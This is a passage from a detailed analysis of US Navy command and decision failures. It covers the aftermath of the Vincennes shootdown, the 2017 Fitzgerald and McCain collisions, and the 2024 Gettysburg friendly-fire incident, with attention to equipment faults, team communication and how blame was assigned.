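One of Crowe's arguments is weak. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile," and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. But standing instructions applied that label to every track from Iran, including airliners, so it could not distinguish this aircraft from an airliner. Crist ordered a correction to those instructions. Fogarty's opinions are also closer to Crist's than to Crowe's. He described altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only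 on the Aegis data.

Crist also issued an administrative censure to one officer, whose name the Pentagon removed from the public copy of the Fogarty report. Crist criticized the senior air-defense officer most. In his endorsement, included in the public copy, Crowe recommended dropping the censure. He thought the officer's performance did not amount to culpability and noted that a letter of censure was supposed to be private, which was impossible in so public a case. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed and directed Crist to withdraw the censure. No one received formal punishment, and Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour.

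### Scenario fulfillment

Because the tapes and the testimony disagreed, Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They arrived after the hearings had ended and proposed "scenario fulfillment," in which people who have become convinced of a story may unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The crew expected an attack over the holiday weekend, knew that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, and had heard that one was approaching. The tactical information coordinator reported that the aircraft was diving and speeding up, as an attacker would be expected to do.

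The crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 explains the direction of the error well. It also explains why people ignored the second IFF check, the call of "possible commercial aircraft" and the numbers on their own consoles. It explains the source of the false altitude less convincingly, because the operator sending warnings to an "Iranian fighter" still read out correct altitudes of 7,000 and 9,000 feet. People could therefore believe in the F-14 and report the data accurately. Swapping range and altitude would explain the false numbers more directly, though belief in the F-14 would still explain why no one questioned them.

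The explanation based on expectations is also hard to test, because almost any mistake that matches what a person expected can count as support. Dotterway argued that stress mattered less than investigators supposed and blamed a lack of corrective feedback, since nothing in the system forced the team to notice that it was dealing with two aircraft. This criticism is useful even if Rogers's track-number account is only partly right. Stress and expectation are normal in combat, so a team needs a routine for catching the errors they cause. The Navy responded mainly to the stress findings, and its TADMUS research program followed.

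### Whether this was automation bias

Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's code, course and steady climb, but the crew gave more weight to one another's reports than to the computers, and the senior air-defense officer said so openly. The case therefore does not fit the usual picture of automation bias. The crew also fired the missiles manually. Rogers turned a key, the ship's coordinator ordered the engagement, and the missile system supervisor asked for spoken confirmation before pressing the final button, but none of them caught the error.

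The identification supervisor on *Vincennes* accepted a machine's reading without checking which part of the sky it came from. The reading was genuine, but the equipment made it easy to assign it to the wrong aircraft. On *Sides*, Carlson deferred to Aegis, a more advanced system that he could not see. He trusted the system, but the danger came from how its operators were using it.

Crowe stressed that Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgment. That is fair, but it does not settle how well the system presented the facts people needed for that judgment.

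### The changes recommended in 1988

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider an option to show altitude directly on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected track. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending." He and Carlucci had watched a partial reconstruction at an Aegis test site, and Crowe thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays.

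The range-gate change would have addressed the most likely source of the false military code. Showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending would also have improved the display, since a single altitude reading does not indicate this. Neither change would have helped an officer who relied only on spoken reports, as the senior air-defense officer did despite having an altitude readout in front of him.

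Fogarty's other recommendations concerned people and procedures. He wanted *Vincennes* to strengthen the air-defense coordinator's position and relieve the senior officer of radio duty. He proposed including an aircraft's transponder code in warnings so that its pilot could recognize that they were meant for that aircraft. He also wanted crews to train for situations with civilian traffic nearby. For example, some target drones could follow paths like those of airliners during live missile exercises, so that crews would practice deciding not to fire.

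## The Fitzgerald and McCain collisions of 2017

In 2017 two Aegis destroyers based at Yokosuka, Japan, collided with merchant ships in the dark. On June 17 the container ship *ACX Crystal* struck USS *Fitzgerald* off the Izu Peninsula, and seven sailors drowned. On August 21 the tanker *Alnic MC* struck USS *John S. McCain* near Singapore, and ten sailors died.

Neither destroyer was in combat when it collided. *Fitzgerald*'s CIC had about twenty minutes to detect a 728-foot container ship, but the people on watch there were unaware of it, according to the US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017). The *Vincennes* team, by contrast, knew an aircraft was there but misread it for seven minutes.

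The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* gives public timelines for both accidents. Rear Admiral Brian Fort led a more detailed internal investigation of the *Fitzgerald* collision. The Navy kept his report secret, partly because it expected lawsuits, but Navy Times (2019) obtained a copy and compared it with court testimony. Most of what the public knows about conditions inside *Fitzgerald*'s CIC comes from that reporting.

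### Twenty minutes off Japan

*Fitzgerald* left port on June 16, spent the day training and loading ammunition, and headed out to sea at about 11 p.m. The captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, had left the bridge by about 11:05. The officer of the deck was then in charge of taking the ship across busy shipping lanes at 20 knots.

On five occasions between 23:50 and 01:08, merchant ships came within three nautical miles of the Fitzgerald, and no one made the report that the captain's standing orders required.

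| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:08 | *Fitzgerald* crosses the bow of one ship at about 650 yards |
| 01:10 | *Crystal* is 11 nautical miles away, ahead and to the right; watchstanders try to start a radar track on it and fail |
| 01:17 | The officer of the deck plots a ship believed to be *Crystal* and calculates that it will pass 1,500 yards away |
| 01:20 | The junior officer of the deck sights *Crystal* and reports that it will cross *Fitzgerald*'s path |
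| 01:22 | The junior officer recommends slowing; the officer of the deck replies that this would complicate the picture |
| 01:25 | *Crystal* is 3 nautical miles away |
| 01:27 | The officer of the deck orders a right turn, cancels it, then orders more speed and a hard left turn; no one carries out the new orders |
| 01:29 | A more senior sailor takes the helm and carries them out |
| 01:30:34 | *Crystal* hits *Fitzgerald*'s right side |

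The distance between the ships shrank by eight nautical miles in the fifteen minutes after 01:10, a closing speed of 32 knots. At that rate the last three miles take a little under six minutes, which matches the time of the collision. Both ships held nearly steady courses and speeds until the last minute or so, so *Crystal* would have stayed in almost the same direction from *Fitzgerald* as it grew closer. Sailors learn to recognize that pattern as a collision course, and two good radar readings a few minutes apart would have revealed it.

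The officer of the deck may have plotted the wrong ship. *Crystal* was one of three large merchant ships approaching close together. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that the *Fitzgerald* crew's attention was probably on another container ship, which was running parallel to *Crystal* to the north.

### What the CIC could see

The tactical action officer, Lieutenant Natalie Combs, was the senior officer in the CIC. Navy Times' *Worse than you thought* (2019) reports that Fort found a stack of paperwork at her desk and inferred that she was "most likely consumed and distracted" by it during the three and a half hours of her watch before the collision. Combs fought the charges that followed.

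The operator of the surface warfare console, who was responsible for tracking nearby ships, took a restroom break without getting a relief and returned only minutes before the collision. The other surface watchstanders did not plot the courses of nearby ships by hand or recommend any maneuver to the bridge. The US Navy reviewers also faulted the senior operations specialists and the officers in the room for not correcting the watchstanders.

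The radar operators relied on the SPS-67, a surface search radar separate from the SPY-1. It could track 50 contacts automatically, but the crew had turned that feature off because they believed it caused problems. A former officer of the ship called the trouble "a ghost in the machine," and technicians could not reproduce it in port. According to Fort's testimony, one petty officer instead pressed a button 1,000 times an hour, or once every 3.6 seconds, to follow four or five ships. This left little attention for working out where the ships were going.

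Some operators also did not know how to adjust the radar. They used the rain setting in dry weather, and one told investigators that some radars were so badly tuned that visible ships did not show up. When others asked a supervisor for help, the supervisor told them to "do it how you like it."

Fort's investigators found these equipment faults, most of them months old.

| Equipment | Fault | Attempts to fix it |
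|---|---|---|
| SPS-67 controls | The CIC could not adjust the radar remotely; masking tape covered a dead button | A work order, 194 days old at the time of the collision |
| SPA-25G radar console | Broken for at least four months | None described |
| "Bright Bridge" console | Sailors had taken parts from one console to repair another | A work order, 135 days old |
| Voyage Management System, which replaces paper charts | The bridge unit froze and took several minutes to reset | The Navy cancelled an April repair visit because the ship had to go to sea |
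| Automatic Identification System (AIS) laptop | Crashed constantly; moving it could short out a cable | Replacement by mail after an earlier failure |

Merchant ships use AIS to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. All three approaching ships were transmitting, so the CIC could have used a working receiver to tell which one was *Crystal*. The Navy's public report says only that supervisors did not use the system. In Fort's account, sailors were avoiding a laptop that kept failing, which makes this look less like carelessness. But they had also stopped pressing for repairs. For two of the broken consoles, investigators could find no casualty report, the Navy's formal notice that equipment is out of order.

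Fort also described a CIC littered with food, exercise weights and a spilled bottle of urine. His description is weaker evidence about the watch than the old work orders and the sailors' own statements, because he saw the room after a violent collision and a long fight against flooding.

### Two teams that did not talk

Fort found that the CIC had "zero communication" with the bridge before *Crystal* appeared. The officers on the bridge grew confused by the traffic, while sailors in the CIC considered it a quiet night. The officer of the deck avoided calling the CIC because she distrusted the people there. Defense News' *National Transportation Safety Board faults US Navy for Fitzgerald collision* summarizes a similar finding by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the U.S. agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB found that the bridge crew neither asked for nor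 received adequate help from the CIC's radar operators.

The bridge could take the CIC's silence to mean there was nothing to report, and the CIC could assume from a lack of questions that the officers on the bridge were handling the traffic by sight. The officer of the deck's distrust may have been reasonable, given the state of the CIC, but it removed the check that would have mattered most. Even without trusting the CIC, she could have asked it for a second measurement to compare with her own.

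The bridge's checks were also weak. Lookouts watched only the left side, while all three merchant ships approached from the right. The junior officer of the deck recommended slowing eight and a half minutes before the collision, early enough to avoid it, but did not insist. According to the US Navy report, several people on both watch teams noticed mistakes but did not speak up forcefully.

NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* identifies the probable cause as the bridge team's failure to act early when the rules required *Fitzgerald* to give way, and lists poor communication between the bridge and the CIC as a contributing factor. This ranking seems right, because the bridge steers the ship and had already rejected one good recommendation. But the junior officer who made it had only a visual estimate to set against a calculated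 distance of 1,500 yards. A CIC operator with a good track on *Crystal* could have offered a competing calculation, which the officer of the deck would have found harder to dismiss.

### McCain and the missing steering

The *McCain* collision was mainly a bridge failure, and the CIC had a smaller part in it. The captain had been on the bridge for four hours. His executive officer and navigator had recommended 05:00 for stationing the larger, specially qualified team that normally takes a ship into port, but he decided to wait until 06:00 to give the crew more rest. The ship therefore entered the Singapore Strait's traffic lanes at about 05:20 without that team.

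The helmsman steered from a touch-screen console and could hand over control of the rudders, the throttles or both to the neighboring lee helm console. At 04:36 the captain had ordered the steering into "backup manual" mode, which let other stations take control of it through a menu. As the NTSB explains in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, this mode removed a safeguard against transferring steering by accident.

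| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:19 | The captain sees the helmsman struggling to manage both course and speed, and orders the lee helm to take over speed |
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm console takes over steering as well, by mistake, and the rudders move to the center |
| 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| 05:22:05 | The captain orders 10 knots; the lee helm slows only the left propeller |
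| 05:23:01 | Sailors at a backup station in the stern take control of steering |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes it back |
| 05:23:24 | The lee helm finally matches the two throttles |
| 05:23:27 | The stern station takes control again |
| 05:23:58 | *Alnic* hits the left side of the ship |

*McCain* turned left for three reasons. The helmsman had been holding the rudders one to four degrees to the right to counter a current, so centering them let the ship swing left. The right propeller stayed at 20 knots for more than a minute after the left one slowed, pushing the bow further left. Then the sailor in the stern took control without checking the console there, which was set for 33 degrees of left rudder.

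*McCain*'s steering worked the whole time. The helmsman honestly described what he experienced at his own console, but the officers around him treated his report as a diagnosis. No supervisor knew that steering had moved to the next console, so no one thought to look there. Something similar had happened on *Vincennes*, where the team began treating one operator's "possible F-14" as a definite F-14 within a minute.

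Training and design both contributed to the *McCain* collision. Several sailors handling the controls were on loan from the cruiser *Antietam*, which had a significantly different steering system. Two sailors on loan held qualifications dated the day they arrived. PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision* reproduces the board's finding that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely. The Navy had installed the system a year earlier, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*.

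The CIC could have helped the bridge understand the traffic before the steering problem began. *Alnic* had been on *McCain*'s radar since about 04:54, but the watch did not discuss how to maneuver around it and the three ships near it. Operators had turned off the SPS-67's automatic tracking at about 04:36, and at 05:20 supervisors called the AIS display cluttered and "useless." But once *McCain* began to swing, with *Alnic* less than 600 yards away, the problem had to be fixed at the steering consoles.

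### Why a team built to track missiles missed a ship

*Fitzgerald*'s crew had twenty minutes, compared with the 31 seconds in the earlier example of a fast missile, so a lack of time does not explain the failure. Automation and readiness for missile attack do little to prevent a collision with a merchant ship when sailors follow surface traffic by hand on a poorly tuned radar. An enemy attack also gives everyone in the room a reason to look at the same track, while no such alarm draws attention to one container ship among many.

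Low expectations made this worse. US Navy reviewers examined four accidents from 2017, including the grounding of *Antietam* and the cruiser *Lake Champlain*'s collision with a fishing boat. All four ships had Aegis. Three were doing routine work alone, and each crew had done similar work safely before. *Fitzgerald* had narrowly missed another ship near Sasebo on May 10, but its leaders did not investigate the cause, and the captain at the time later denied that it was a near-collision. A crew that passes 650 yards ahead of another ship without consequences can easily come to consider 1,500 yards safe.

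*Fitzgerald*'s crew had to be aboard by 06:00 on June 16. A sailor who got up for that and did not nap had been awake for at least nineteen and a half hours when *Crystal* hit. Fatigue was widespread. The US Navy review compared sailors' actual hours with the Navy's standard work week and found that they spent 29 percent more time on watch than planned and slept 28 percent less. If the standard allows eight hours of sleep a night, they slept about 5.8 hours. Surveys found complaints about exhaustion, stress and lack of sleep on 21 of the 22 ships based in Japan.

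Some classes of ship were 15 to 20 percent short of sailors in some enlisted specialties. Between May and October 2017, the Navy temporarily moved 49 sailors, including operations specialists, from Japan-based ships under repair to ships that were deploying. This filled empty stations but took the sailors away from their own ships' training and rest. The U.S. Naval Institute's *We were warned … yet here it is for all to see* quotes a ProPublica passage saying that *Fitzgerald*'s radar technician was on medical leave with no replacement, and that shortages made it hard to post lookouts on both sides.

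**Training and certification.** Ships based in Japan cancelled 84 training events because of operational demands. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2017 that 37 percent of the warfare certifications held by crews of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired by June. But a current certificate did not guarantee safe navigation, since all four ships in the Navy's review had passed their navigation certification.

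These conditions explain why an accident was likely, but not why it happened to *Fitzgerald* that night. Fort's team tested 22 of the ship's officers on the rules for avoiding collisions, and they averaged 59 percent. Officers from another destroyer, tested for comparison, did about as badly, though their ship had not been in a collision. *Fitzgerald*'s executive officer, who refused to take the test, pointed out that it was given weeks after the collision, when the officers had been attending memorial services. Tired crews with weak knowledge were common in the fleet, so the officer of the deck's decisions and the breakdown in communication between the bridge and the CIC must be part of the explanation.

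### Who took the blame

Although a captain's responsibility is absolute, the US Navy reports say that no single person bears full responsibility for either collision. For the *Fitzgerald* collision, the NTSB also blamed the Navy's oversight of schedules, training and fatigue, and *Crystal*'s watch officer, who detected the destroyer late and did too little once unsure of its intentions.

The Navy charged *Fitzgerald*'s captain, Commander Bryce Benson, and junior officers with negligent homicide but dropped those charges in June 2018. According to USNI News' *Navy Drops Homicide Charges USS Fitzgerald Commander, Junior Officers* (2018), Benson and Combs still faced general courts-martial, the military's most serious trials, on charges that included negligently endangering the ship and dereliction of duty resulting in death. The Navy dropped all criminal charges against Lieutenant Irian Woodley,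 who had been on duty with Combs, but sent his case to a board that could end his career. The officer of the deck, Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock, pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

The officer who presided over Combs's preliminary hearing heard the evidence about broken equipment and poor training, and recommended a board of inquiry instead of a trial. Admiral James Caldwell, who was in charge of discipline for both collisions, overruled him and sent the case to trial.

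No trial took place. Benson and Combs argued that senior leaders had made a fair trial impossible by improperly influencing the cases. In April 2019 the Navy withdrew the charges, and the secretary of the Navy issued both officers letters of censure (US Navy, *SECNAV Issues Letters of Censure to Fitzgerald Officers*, 2019). Both had already lost their jobs and received non-judicial punishment. Messages to the families attributed the decision to withdraw the charges to "legal reasons" (Navy Times, *In the aftermath of the Fitzgerald collision*, 2019). No court therefore decided how much a tactical action officer must help a bridge team that does not ask for it, or how far broken equipment excuses the people using it.

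### What the Navy changed

The 2017 review treated the bridge and the CIC as one team for avoiding collisions. It called for adding CIC equipment to the simulators where bridge crews train, testing both groups together ashore and at sea, and including emergencies in those tests. It also set a deadline of March 31, 2018, for the surface force to redefine the duties of each bridge and CIC station. Ships were to start transmitting on AIS in heavy traffic. Before the collisions, Navy ships had usually kept it in receive-only mode, so merchant crews lacked a simple way to identify them.

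To reduce fatigue, the US Navy reviewers wanted every ship to adopt watch schedules that follow the body's daily rhythm, such as three hours on watch and nine off, with a daily routine that protects sleep. The routine mattered on *Lake Champlain*, which already had such a schedule but whose meal times did not fit it. Just before the ship's collision, two junior operators took over the surface watch so that four more senior ones could eat.

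Other changes dealt with the way the Navy sent unready ships to sea. The review called for a new headquarters to train and certify the ships in Japan, inspections of each ship's readiness, and the cancellation of existing plans that let ships operate with expired certifications. It also recommended a system for reporting near misses, which might have drawn attention to *Fitzgerald*'s close call in May.

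Early in 2019 a Navy spokesman told Navy Times that the service had made "significant progress" on the 111 recommendations from its reviews, reaching nearly 75 percent by the end of 2018. That percentage can reflect new instructions or simulators, but it doesn't measure whether officers of the deck now call the CIC when traffic becomes confusing. In 2021 GAO reported that the Navy still needed to do more to manage fatigue, fill gaps in crews and carry out its training reforms.

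In February 2025 the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which does not have Aegis, collided with a merchant ship. The Navy relieved its captain, and US Fleet Forces Command reported that an investigation had found the collision avoidable and faulted the bridge team. One accident in a large fleet is weak evidence of how well the reforms worked overall, and the finding concerns the carrier's bridge, not its CIC. *Truman* was the flagship of the strike group in which *Gettysburg* had fired on American jets two months earlier.

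## The Gettysburg friendly-fire investigation

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* over the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its pilot and weapon systems officer ejected, and both survived. The second passed close behind another jet, which landed safely. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

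The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation on December 4, 2025. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different strike group, oversaw it. Air Force Times, which describes the document in the most detail, gives its length as 152 pages. RNA Media's *US Navy Friendly-Fire Shootdown In Red Sea Exposes Deep Strain, Failures* (2025) gives 600 pages, which may be the combined length of the four *Truman* investigations released that day.

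Published times also differ. According to Air Force Times, the investigators placed both launches between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich Mean Time on December 21. That was 2:25 a.m. on December 22 in Yemen and 1:25 a.m. in Egypt. The War Zone puts the shooting shortly before 2 a.m. local time, and retired Captain Kevin Eyer, in Station HYPO, puts it around 3 a.m. The differences probably come from rounding and the choice of time zone.

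The public learned about the three jets in stages. Fortune (2024) carried the first statement from U.S. Central Command, which mentioned only the jet that *Gettysburg* hit. Fox News reported the second missile two days later. In a January 2025 speech, Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second-ranking officer, said the cruiser had fired on "F/A-18s," in the plural (Breaking Defense, 2025). The public learned of the third jet only from the investigation.

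### Seven days out of 45

*Gettysburg* was in charge of air defense for the strike group, but its crew had little practice working with the carrier's aircraft. The group had planned to train at sea together for ten days, but a shortage of refueling ships on the U.S. East Coast cut that to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the crews had to finish each item and move on to the next, and never had time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

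During the deployment, the cruiser *Gettysburg* and the carrier *Truman* spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart. They operated together on seven of the 45 days before the shooting. *Gettysburg* entered the Red Sea on December 18, so about half of those seven days may have come after it was within reach of Houthi missiles. Air Force Times says *Truman* arrived ten days before the shooting, but it also says the cruiser followed four days after the carrier. That puts the carrier's arrival at December 14 and agrees with the seven days that other accounts give.

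The ship's equipment had been failing for weeks. American ships and aircraft exchange tracks over a radio network called Link 16. Each aircraft also broadcasts its own position and identity over the network, in a PPLI message, so a ship should be able to identify a friendly jet without querying it. Investigators found that the cruiser's Link 16 had "noticeably degraded" and had dropped out many times in the preceding days and hours. Business Insider reports that the Navy had recognized "significant degradation" in the ship's main system for working with other units early in the deployment. The problems affected tracking, identification and the coordination of weapons.

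IFF was worse. Watchstanders described several intermittent faults:

- old replies that stayed on the display
- encrypted Mode 5 replies from friendly aircraft that did not appear
- replies that did not match the tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft
- false tracks that moved in spirals

An intermittent IFF fault can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown, because a crew whose IFF usually works may take a missing reply seriously instead of looking for other evidence, as a crew without IFF would. The War Zone reports that information about the failures did not move properly up the chain of command, and Air Force Times says the strike group left the IFF problems largely unaddressed.

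### A plan the watch did not understand

On December 21 the strike group carried out its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. No one from *Gettysburg* took part in planning them. The carrier's air wing prepared an air defense briefing, but the air and missile defense commander, a role that belonged to *Gettysburg*, had not fully approved it, and not every unit involved received it. According to The Aviationist, investigators found that several people on the cruiser's CIC watch were unclear about the timing of the strikes, the possible Houthi response, and the return-to-force plan. Such a plan sets out how aircraft should return so that ships can recognize them, for example by flying certain routes at certain altitudes.

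The strikes began at about 17:00, apparently also in Greenwich Mean Time. Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders switched some strike jets to defending the ships, which surprised Captain Justin Hodges, *Gettysburg*'s commanding officer. He called his superiors to voice concern. Hodges therefore knew that the air plan had changed and had reason to doubt any count of friendly aircraft based on the original plan.

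As the jets returned to the carrier, some communications went unacknowledged. Observers on *Gettysburg* came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. There was also confusion about whether the Houthi attack had ended.

The CIC watch changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. The handover left this out, though it affected how they should read every unidentified track on the screen. Meanwhile, the ship's helicopter was coming in to land. A cruiser shuts down part of its radar coverage to protect a landing helicopter, and *Gettysburg* did not restore full coverage until shortly before the engagements. The E-2D radar plane overhead, which might have filled the gap, was having radar trouble.

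### From friend to "unknown" to missile

The investigation explains most of how the crew came to misidentify the jets, and Eyer's commentary suggests what might fill some of the gaps. Eyer wrote in early 2025, drawing on people familiar with parts of the incident, so his account has less authority than the investigation, but the Navy's redactions make it hard to replace.

1. The watch believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier.
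2. The helicopter landing reduced the radar coverage. According to Eyer, the ship lost the jet during this period and detected it again afterward.
3. The crew had no usable IFF reply or Link 16 identity for the jets, so their tracks carried the label "unknown."
4. The strike group had been under attack. Eyer says ships in that situation must shoot at anything "not positively identified as friendly."
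5. The jets were approaching the carrier, as an anti-ship missile would. The CIC team decided that they were cruise missiles.

The last step required more than a missing reply, since "unknown" covers many kinds of aircraft. The aircraft's speed should have counted against taking that step. Jets returning to a carrier at night typically slow to about 250 knots (130 m/s) as they line up to land, then slow further, while the subsonic missile in the earlier examples flew at 300 m/s. A steady radar track would have shown the difference, but the ship may have had only a short time to measure it, and the published accounts do not give the recorded speeds. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly.

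The automatic Mode 5 challenge should still have blocked the shot. Eyer says it failed because Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and electronic warfare reports repeatedly got stuck in Command and Decision, the computers that maintain the ship's tracks. If so, a single software problem could have suppressed three signs that the jet was friendly, and the crew would have seen their absence as three independent reasons for suspicion. However, Eyer also passes on a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, in which case the ship would have received no PPLI messages from it.

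A small calculation shows why it mattered that the watch did not know about the IFF fault. When an aircraft fails to reply, the odds that it is a missile should rise by a factor of

L = P(no reply | missile) / P(no reply | friendly jet)

L is the probability of getting no reply from a missile, which is 1 because missiles never reply, divided by the probability of getting no reply from a friendly jet. As an invented example, suppose that working equipment misses the replies of 2 percent of friendly jets and faulty equipment misses half. L is then 50 with working equipment and 2 with faulty equipment. If the odds that a new track is a missile start at 1 to 10, a missing reply raises them to 5 to 1 with working equipment but only to 1 to 5 with faulty equipment. An operator who did not know about the fault could reason correctly from the display and still greatly overestimate the odds that the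 track was a missile.

### The people who could have stopped it

Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident," according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. But the watchstanders did not provide "forceful backup," the Navy's term for speaking up when something looks wrong and persisting until someone responds.

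The table lists the people who, by either account, had contrary information or the power to intervene.

| Person | What they knew or could do | What went wrong | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on *Gettysburg* with IFF data | Received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet | The ship lost the jet and redetected it as an apparent missile; the reply did not stop the shot | Eyer |
| Electronic warfare operator on *Gettysburg* | Recognized the jet's radar signals | Reported by button, and the message got stuck | Eyer |
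| Sailors on *Gettysburg* who had seen the IFF faults | Knew that a missing reply meant little | The new watch did not know | Investigation |
| Captain of *Gettysburg* | Could forbid the shots; knew the air plan had changed | Had little awareness of the situation | Investigation |
| Someone on *Truman* | Said on the air-defense circuit that the jet was friendly | Did not persist or speak forcefully enough | Eyer |
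| The strike group's lawyer | Saw friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile | Noticed only at 23:25, when the shooting had begun or was about to | Investigation |
| Battle watch captain on *Truman* | Could stop an engagement for the admiral | Gave no stop order for almost five minutes | Investigation |
| Strike group commander | Could overrule *Gettysburg* | Did not stop the second shot | Investigation |

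Of the two operators in Eyer's account, one had evidence from a transponder and the other from radar signals. Either operator could have been mistaken, but their evidence together would have made a strong case that the jet was friendly. The air-defense coordinator and tactical action officer were supposed to combine such reports. Published accounts do not describe what either officer heard or said that night, so it is unclear whether they missed the reports, dismissed them or never received them.

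The failure of the electronic warfare report is the simplest to explain. Eyer says the Navy's engineering command had known since 2021 that such messages could get stuck. An operator who didn't know this could reasonably have assumed that pressing the button was enough and seen no need to repeat the report aloud.

According to Eyer, the person who spoke up on *Truman* used the right circuit but could not get through the noise of the final moments. Someone who hears a cruiser preparing to fire at a missile has to consider that the cruiser may be right and that interrupting could get people killed, so the failed warning does not necessarily show a lack of persistence. The Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet," can interrupt a conversation faster than an explanation, but according to Air Force Times, it was too late to use it by the time commanders saw what was happening.

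The aircrews had little chance to identify themselves. The crew of the first jet saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was aimed at a drone they had also been looking for. They realized they were the target only when it turned toward them. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and the crew of the second jet sent several mayday calls. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. A helicopter commander who saw the missile told investigators there had been no warning before the shot.

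### Five minutes on the carrier

The battle watch captain follows the whole battle for the admiral. The investigators found that for "almost five minutes" after the first report of an engagement at 23:25, this officer did not negate the engagement or order the cruiser to break engage, hold fire or cease fire.

Both missiles left the ship within the first minute or two of that period, so most of the five minutes came too late to prevent either launch. Anyone on the carrier would have found it very difficult to stop the first shot, but there may have been time to stop the second. The War Zone describes the second jet as a minute behind the first. The earlier examples allowed 40 seconds for a superior to object and the ship to respond, which leaves 20 seconds, enough only for someone who recognizes the mistake almost at once. The investigators nevertheless found that the admiral should have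 stopped the second shot. Even a later "hold fire" order might have affected the missile in flight.

The rest of the delay still put other aircraft at risk. If *Gettysburg* had fired at the third jet, it would have done so without any order from the carrier to stop. Under command by negation, the cruiser's crew could take the lack of an order as consent.

People on the carrier had better information than those on the cruiser. The lawyer, whose job was not to identify aircraft, could see "blue tracks" (friendly aircraft), and the carrier was preparing to land the jets that *Gettysburg* was shooting at. The strike group therefore had the separate view of events that makes a superior's veto useful, but no one with authority acted on it in time.

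### What happened to the second missile

Accounts differ on whether anyone on *Gettysburg* tried to save the second jet. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, while The Washington Times says that it deactivated. According to Air Force Times and The War Zone, which describe what the aircrew saw, the pilot switched on the afterburners and held off ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet before hitting the water. A Super Hornet is about 60 feet long, so this is consistent with the 100 feet that Fox News reported in 2024.

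These versions can all be true. Missiles of this type normally coast after the motor burns out, so the burnout alone does not explain the miss. If someone had cut off the guidance, the missile might have flown past the jet as the crew described. The Maritime Executive reported in 2024 that the Navy was looking into this possibility.

If a watchstander did stop the missile, this was the only veto that worked that night. The published accounts do not explain who used it or what persuaded them, or who decided not to fire at the third jet and why. These details would help show what makes a team recognize its mistake.

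### Who was responsible

The investigators placed the most blame on Hodges. They judged the decision to fire wrong given all the information available and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent," according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his choices, and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shooting.

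The *Gettysburg* investigators judged Hodges's decision by the information available to him, including information his team may never have given him. This standard is stricter than the one General Crist and Admiral Crowe applied in 1988, when they judged Captain Rogers by what he knew at the time. It fits the Navy's rule that a captain is responsible for everything aboard, and it gives captains a reason to build a team that brings them bad news. But it can be unfair. If Eyer is right that the Navy delivered software with serious faults and did not tell the ship, Hodges could not have known why messages were disappearing.

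The investigators answered that Hodges had been able to understand and reduce the problems with both the equipment and the crew's proficiency. That is persuasive for the visible faults. A captain can make sure each new watch knows that IFF keeps failing without knowing why it fails, and can ask the carrier whether any jets are still flying before shooting at an unknown.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him of command, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. In the Navy, the incoming officer "relieves" the outgoing one at any change of command, so the word does not necessarily mean dismissal. Eyer noted that the Navy did not call his departure a relief for cause, but thought Hodges's career was over anyway.

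Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame in his endorsement of the report. "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, he wrote, referring to the state of its equipment and its proficiency. He believed an accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better backup. Each problem was tolerable by itself. A ship can fight with unreliable IFF if its crew knows the plan and has practiced with the air wing. The risk came from the combination, which officers above the ship could see better than its crew.

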